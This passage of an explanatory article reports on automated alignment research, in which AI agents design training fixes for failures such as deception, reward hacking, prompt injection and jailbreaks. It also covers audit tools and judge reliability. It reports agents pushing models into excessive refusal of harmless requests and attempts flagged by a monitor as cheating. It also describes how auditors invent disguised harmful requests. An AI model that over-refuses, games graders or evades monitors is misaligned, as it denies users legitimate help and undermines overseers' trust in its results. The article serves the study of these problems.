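| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
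| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or in a tool's output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it should not | 57% |
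| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The top-ranked method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then selected the leading method with the best hidden-benchmark score for each failure and ran two further tests. This selection turned the hidden benchmark into a validation set, so they used open-ended audits, in which one model questions another, as the final test. The chosen methods reduced the unwanted behaviour in almost every audit and also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

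The hidden benchmarks are narrower than their names suggest. Chen and colleagues required each one to test the same mechanism as the visible benchmarks, in new situations. For example, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, so the deception result doesn't show that the model would refuse an instruction to lie.

The training also lowered scores for following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, but with 200 to 300 questions per test, this check could only catch drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The first version of the paper described general capability as preserved, and the later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026),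 changed this to "largely" preserved.

A higher benchmark score didn't always mean a better audit result. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on a ten-point scale where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking lowered this to 5.4 and the top method lowered it to 5.7, but the difference between the two methods is within the margin of error. On prompt injection, the middle method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the top method lowered it to 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they can't tell whether the benefit levels off.

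### The training data that agents wrote

The winning method for deception closely resembles the edited film reviews. A model may know that Canberra is the capital of Australia but still go along with a document that names Sydney. The agent wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. It trained the model to continue from the true statement and correct the false one, so the model could not succeed by contradicting every document.

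The agent also anticipated that a model trained to ignore text added to a question might start to ignore legitimate requests, such as a request for a particular format. So it added examples in which the model had to follow such requests. In data augmentation terms, it specified that the model's answer should depend on the truth and on formatting requests, but not on pressure.

Of the 1,601 proposed methods, 55% used matched pairs of this kind. Almost all filled in templates, and 74% used answers written by the model being trained.

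Better data alone closed little of the gap on sycophancy. Chen and colleagues repeated that search with restrictions on the methods. Agents that could build any data but had to use ordinary fine-tuning closed 4.5% of the gap. When they could also train the model to match a frozen copy of itself, they closed 18.7%, compared with 26.4% without restrictions. Each figure comes from a single search, so small differences mean little, but changing the training objective clearly had a large effect here.

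### Comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in AI safety to propose methods. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while the six human proposals closed an average of 20%.

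The agents had an advantage because they could improve their ideas over many attempts, while the researchers submitted theirs without seeing any results. The agents' score is also somewhat too high because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas. The experiment does show that agents can cheaply test far more methods than people can. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a researcher $150.

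Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which agents started from one of the human proposals with 30 in which they did not, and both groups reached similar scores. Giving each of five agents a different idea for preventing jailbreaks made their early attempts more varied, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts.

The runs without a human idea still relied on human work, because all the agents read the same published research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on an earlier paper. The experiment therefore tested whether a researcher's suggestion helps agents that have already read the literature, and for these failures it apparently didn't.

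### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In the main experiment, a strong model improved much weaker ones. Developers may eventually want an existing model to help train a stronger successor. Chen and colleagues tested this by using Claude Sonnet 5 to try to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores slightly lower on a general capability index, 156 against 158. The early version had received some training in good behaviour, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

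Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. It worked on all ten failures at once and tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. Anthropic's full training of the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

These figures may overstate how effective the small dataset is. Sonnet 5 was optimising the same kind of audit score that the comparison uses, and the audit covered only the ten failures, whereas Anthropic's own training has to address many other problems. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

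### When agents have only one benchmark

To find out why the methods worked on hidden tests, Chen and colleagues gave some agents a single benchmark to improve. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). It closed 69.4% of the gap on the hidden benchmark, so its gains could transfer to other benchmarks, but not reliably.

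The result also depends on how the scores are combined. The ordinary average of 70.9%, 2.0% and −11.9% is about 20%, which looks like moderate progress. But the researchers chose the geometric mean, with which a method scores above zero only if it improves every benchmark. This method would score zero because it made one benchmark worse.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a clearer result. It used three teams of eight agents, and each team optimised a different benchmark. The table shows how much of the gap the median agent's best method closed on its team's benchmark.

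| Benchmark the team optimised | Gap closed on it |
|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |

Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winner on three benchmarks the team had not optimised for. On average, the scores changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. For every team, the score improved on one benchmark and got worse on the other two.

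This is another example of underspecification, because models can score well on one benchmark without refusing harmful requests in general. Adding benchmarks with different kinds of attack rules out more of these models. The visible jailbreak tests in the main experiment included meaningless suffixes, role-play and reworded requests, so a method that handled only one kind would have scored poorly.

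Optimising a single benchmark also encouraged agents to make the model refuse almost everything. On StrongREJECT, methods that the researchers rejected for excessive refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for the methods they accepted. The worst model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

### What people decided in advance

People added the separate check for excessive refusal because they expected this problem. The check had a large effect in another experiment, where twelve agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten failures at once. The highest-scoring submission scored 48.0 but failed because it refused too many harmless requests, and the best submission that passed every check scored 21.6. Without the refusal check, the agents' search would have favoured a less helpful model. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed this check.

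Before the search began, people also chose the ten failures, defined each as a specific behaviour, and decided which general abilities the training had to preserve. For every candidate benchmark, they read about 25 questions and 25 model responses to check that the answer key was right and that the test measured the intended behaviour rather than the model's confusion about the task.

Even in the runs without a human research idea, the agents received a great deal of written information about the goal. The briefing on hallucination, for example, said that the model should assert only what the source supports while remaining useful. It also listed the model's current score on each benchmark, with a one-line hint on how to improve it. The benchmarks were themselves information about the goal, since a validation set expresses what its author wants.

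People also set the rules for a fair attempt. A monitoring model flagged 2.4% of the attempts as cheating, and none of those attempts are among the reported methods. A model that made more effort to evade the monitor might be harder to catch.

### Tests that AI systems write

The audits in the study used Petri, an open-source tool that automates much of model testing. Language models act as the auditor, which runs the test, the target, which takes it, and the judge, which grades the conversation. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

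A person writes a seed, a short description of what to investigate. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an auditor model then invents a user, writes the target model's system prompt and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns. It can also simulate tool results and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach. A judge model gives scores from 1 to 10 and cites the messages that support them. Petri comes with more than 170 seeds and 38 grading dimensions, and people can add their own.

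In the jailbreak audits, the seed required the auditor to make one clearly harmful request and invent a disguise for it. The grading instructions assigned a 1 to a clear refusal, 5 to 7 to meaningful partial help, and 8 to 10 to concrete help with the harmful aim. The auditor could invent any number of disguises, but the seed defined the behaviour to look for and the grading instructions defined how bad each response was.

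A related tool, Petri Bloom, generates a set of tests for one behaviour, which the user still has to name. People also need to check the output. Anthropic describes Petri's scores as a way to find the most concerning conversations so that people can read them.

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested whether such audits measure anything real when there is no answer key. They used eight scenarios on safety and legal questions in Norwegian to compare ordinary models with copies altered to remove the tendency to refuse. A useful audit should give the ordinary models better scores. With reasonably capable auditors and judges, the audit ranked a random run of an ordinary model above a random run of an altered one at least 89% of the time. Petri also passed their checks.

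The scores depended on the auditor and the judge as well as the target, the model being tested. After allowing for the other two roles, the target explained about 52% of the remaining variation in scores, the auditor 28% and the judge 25%. (Each share is calculated separately, so they don't add up to 100%.) Changing the judge mostly raised or lowered all the scores together, so comparisons between models still held. Changing the auditor could alter those comparisons, since some auditors find weaknesses that others miss.

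Gautam and colleagues stress that passing these checks doesn't make an audit a valid measure of safety in a particular setting. For a Norwegian public service, someone who knows the service still has to judge whether the eight scenarios cover what could go wrong.

### How well machine graders match people

Language models now grade much as people do when questions have fairly clear answers. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) used a language model to grade answers in long data-analysis tasks. Human reviewers who could not see the model's verdicts reached the same verdict in 419 of 450 cases (93%). *DailySafe* (2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5's verdicts with manual ones on 300 everyday conversations involving images. They matched in 89.7% of cases on safety and 88.0% on helpfulness. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested 37 models with five grading prompts and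 concluded that language models are a workable alternative to people for basic checks of quality and security.

The remaining errors may matter more when an agent optimises the grade. In *LongDS-Bench*, the grader passed 22 answers that people considered wrong and failed 9 that they considered right. Half of the sampled answers were ones it had passed, so about one in ten of its passes was a mistake. That error rate is tolerable for estimating an average score, but an agent that makes hundreds of attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to select methods that benefit from the grader's mistakes.

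Small models can be poor judges of serious failures. Gautam and colleagues compared several local models with GPT-5 as judges. Of the responses that GPT-5 rated as severe failures, a four-billion-parameter model rated 44% as minor or harmless. Models with 35 and 122 billion parameters did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 reversed about 4% of its own severe ratings when it graded the responses again. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5 rather than with people, so they don't count errors that GPT-5 shares with the smaller judges.

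The choice of grader matters most where people haven't settled what counts as a good answer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026) compared how six models graded the same responses. The judges were more consistent about violence and other obvious harms than about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most responses with such advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it at all, and the other five models mostly disagreed.

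Haiku was applying a stricter standard, and the responses couldn't show whether that standard was right. A bank and a consumer website might reasonably choose different ones. The judges had to grade whether each response was safe, but the grading prompt didn't define "safe", so each judge used its own definition. More detailed instructions could settle this particular disagreement, but someone would have to write them.

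The format of the task can also change a verdict. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a study of graders for computer code, describes earlier research in which such judges approximated human preferences on average but were sensitive to the model used and the wording of the prompt. An engineer who reports only a score therefore omits choices that can affect it.

### Tasks without clear criteria

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute examine plans to have AI agents do most of the research on making future, more powerful AI safe. Their paper, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), argues that automated research could mislead its users even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

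Tasks are crisp when experts can readily agree on whether the work is correct, and fuzzy when there are no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically unreliable, as it is when deciding what a set of experiments implies about a new model's behaviour in the real world. If people train agents by rewarding research that looks convincing, the remaining errors will be the ones people tend to miss.

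Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons automation may make this worse. Agents can make mistakes that no person would make, such as giving a file a name that reveals the purpose of a secret test to the model taking it. They can produce more work than people have time to check, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if all ten share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they would all miss the flaw if it were false, the chance is at least 5%. Someone who treated the studies as independent would be far too confident, even if the 10% figure was correct for each study.

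Researchers in other fields often correct such errors when later experiments fail. Developers of a very powerful AI system may not get this chance, because the first clear evidence of a mistake could be harm caused by the deployed system. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks that people can't check, or they could split difficult judgements into easier ones. The first remedy requires a way to know that the skill has carried over, and the second still leaves people to combine many uncertain and related judgements.

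The August results don't refute this argument, because they concern failures that people could already measure. Chen and colleagues cite the argument as one reason for choosing such failures. The first version of their paper states that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, determines whether a fix works. The later version contrasts benchmarks and evaluations chosen in advance with open-ended human judgement. This wording is more accurate, since people selected the benchmarks and language models graded some of them.

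Still, the results are evidence against general pessimism about automated research. When the agents had several different benchmarks, their gains carried over to a hidden benchmark and to new conversations, which wouldn't have happened if they had only exploited flaws in the visible tests. Bowkis and colleagues don't test how often agents would produce misleading research on fuzzy tasks, so the size of that risk is unknown.

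The single-benchmark experiment is a small example of this problem. An agent closed 79% of the gap on StrongREJECT, and only the other benchmarks showed that the improvement was narrow. If a failure had only one known test, nobody could make that comparison. Additional tests are also not always independent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in the main study's audits, and the research agents also ran on a Claude model, so they may share some blind spots.

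Some failures have no test because they are new, very rare, or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to study, so the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict the failures of the next generation of models from those of earlier generations. They also suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. This could save weeks of work, but a person or a monitoring system would first have to detect the behaviour and identify it as a failure to supply those examples.
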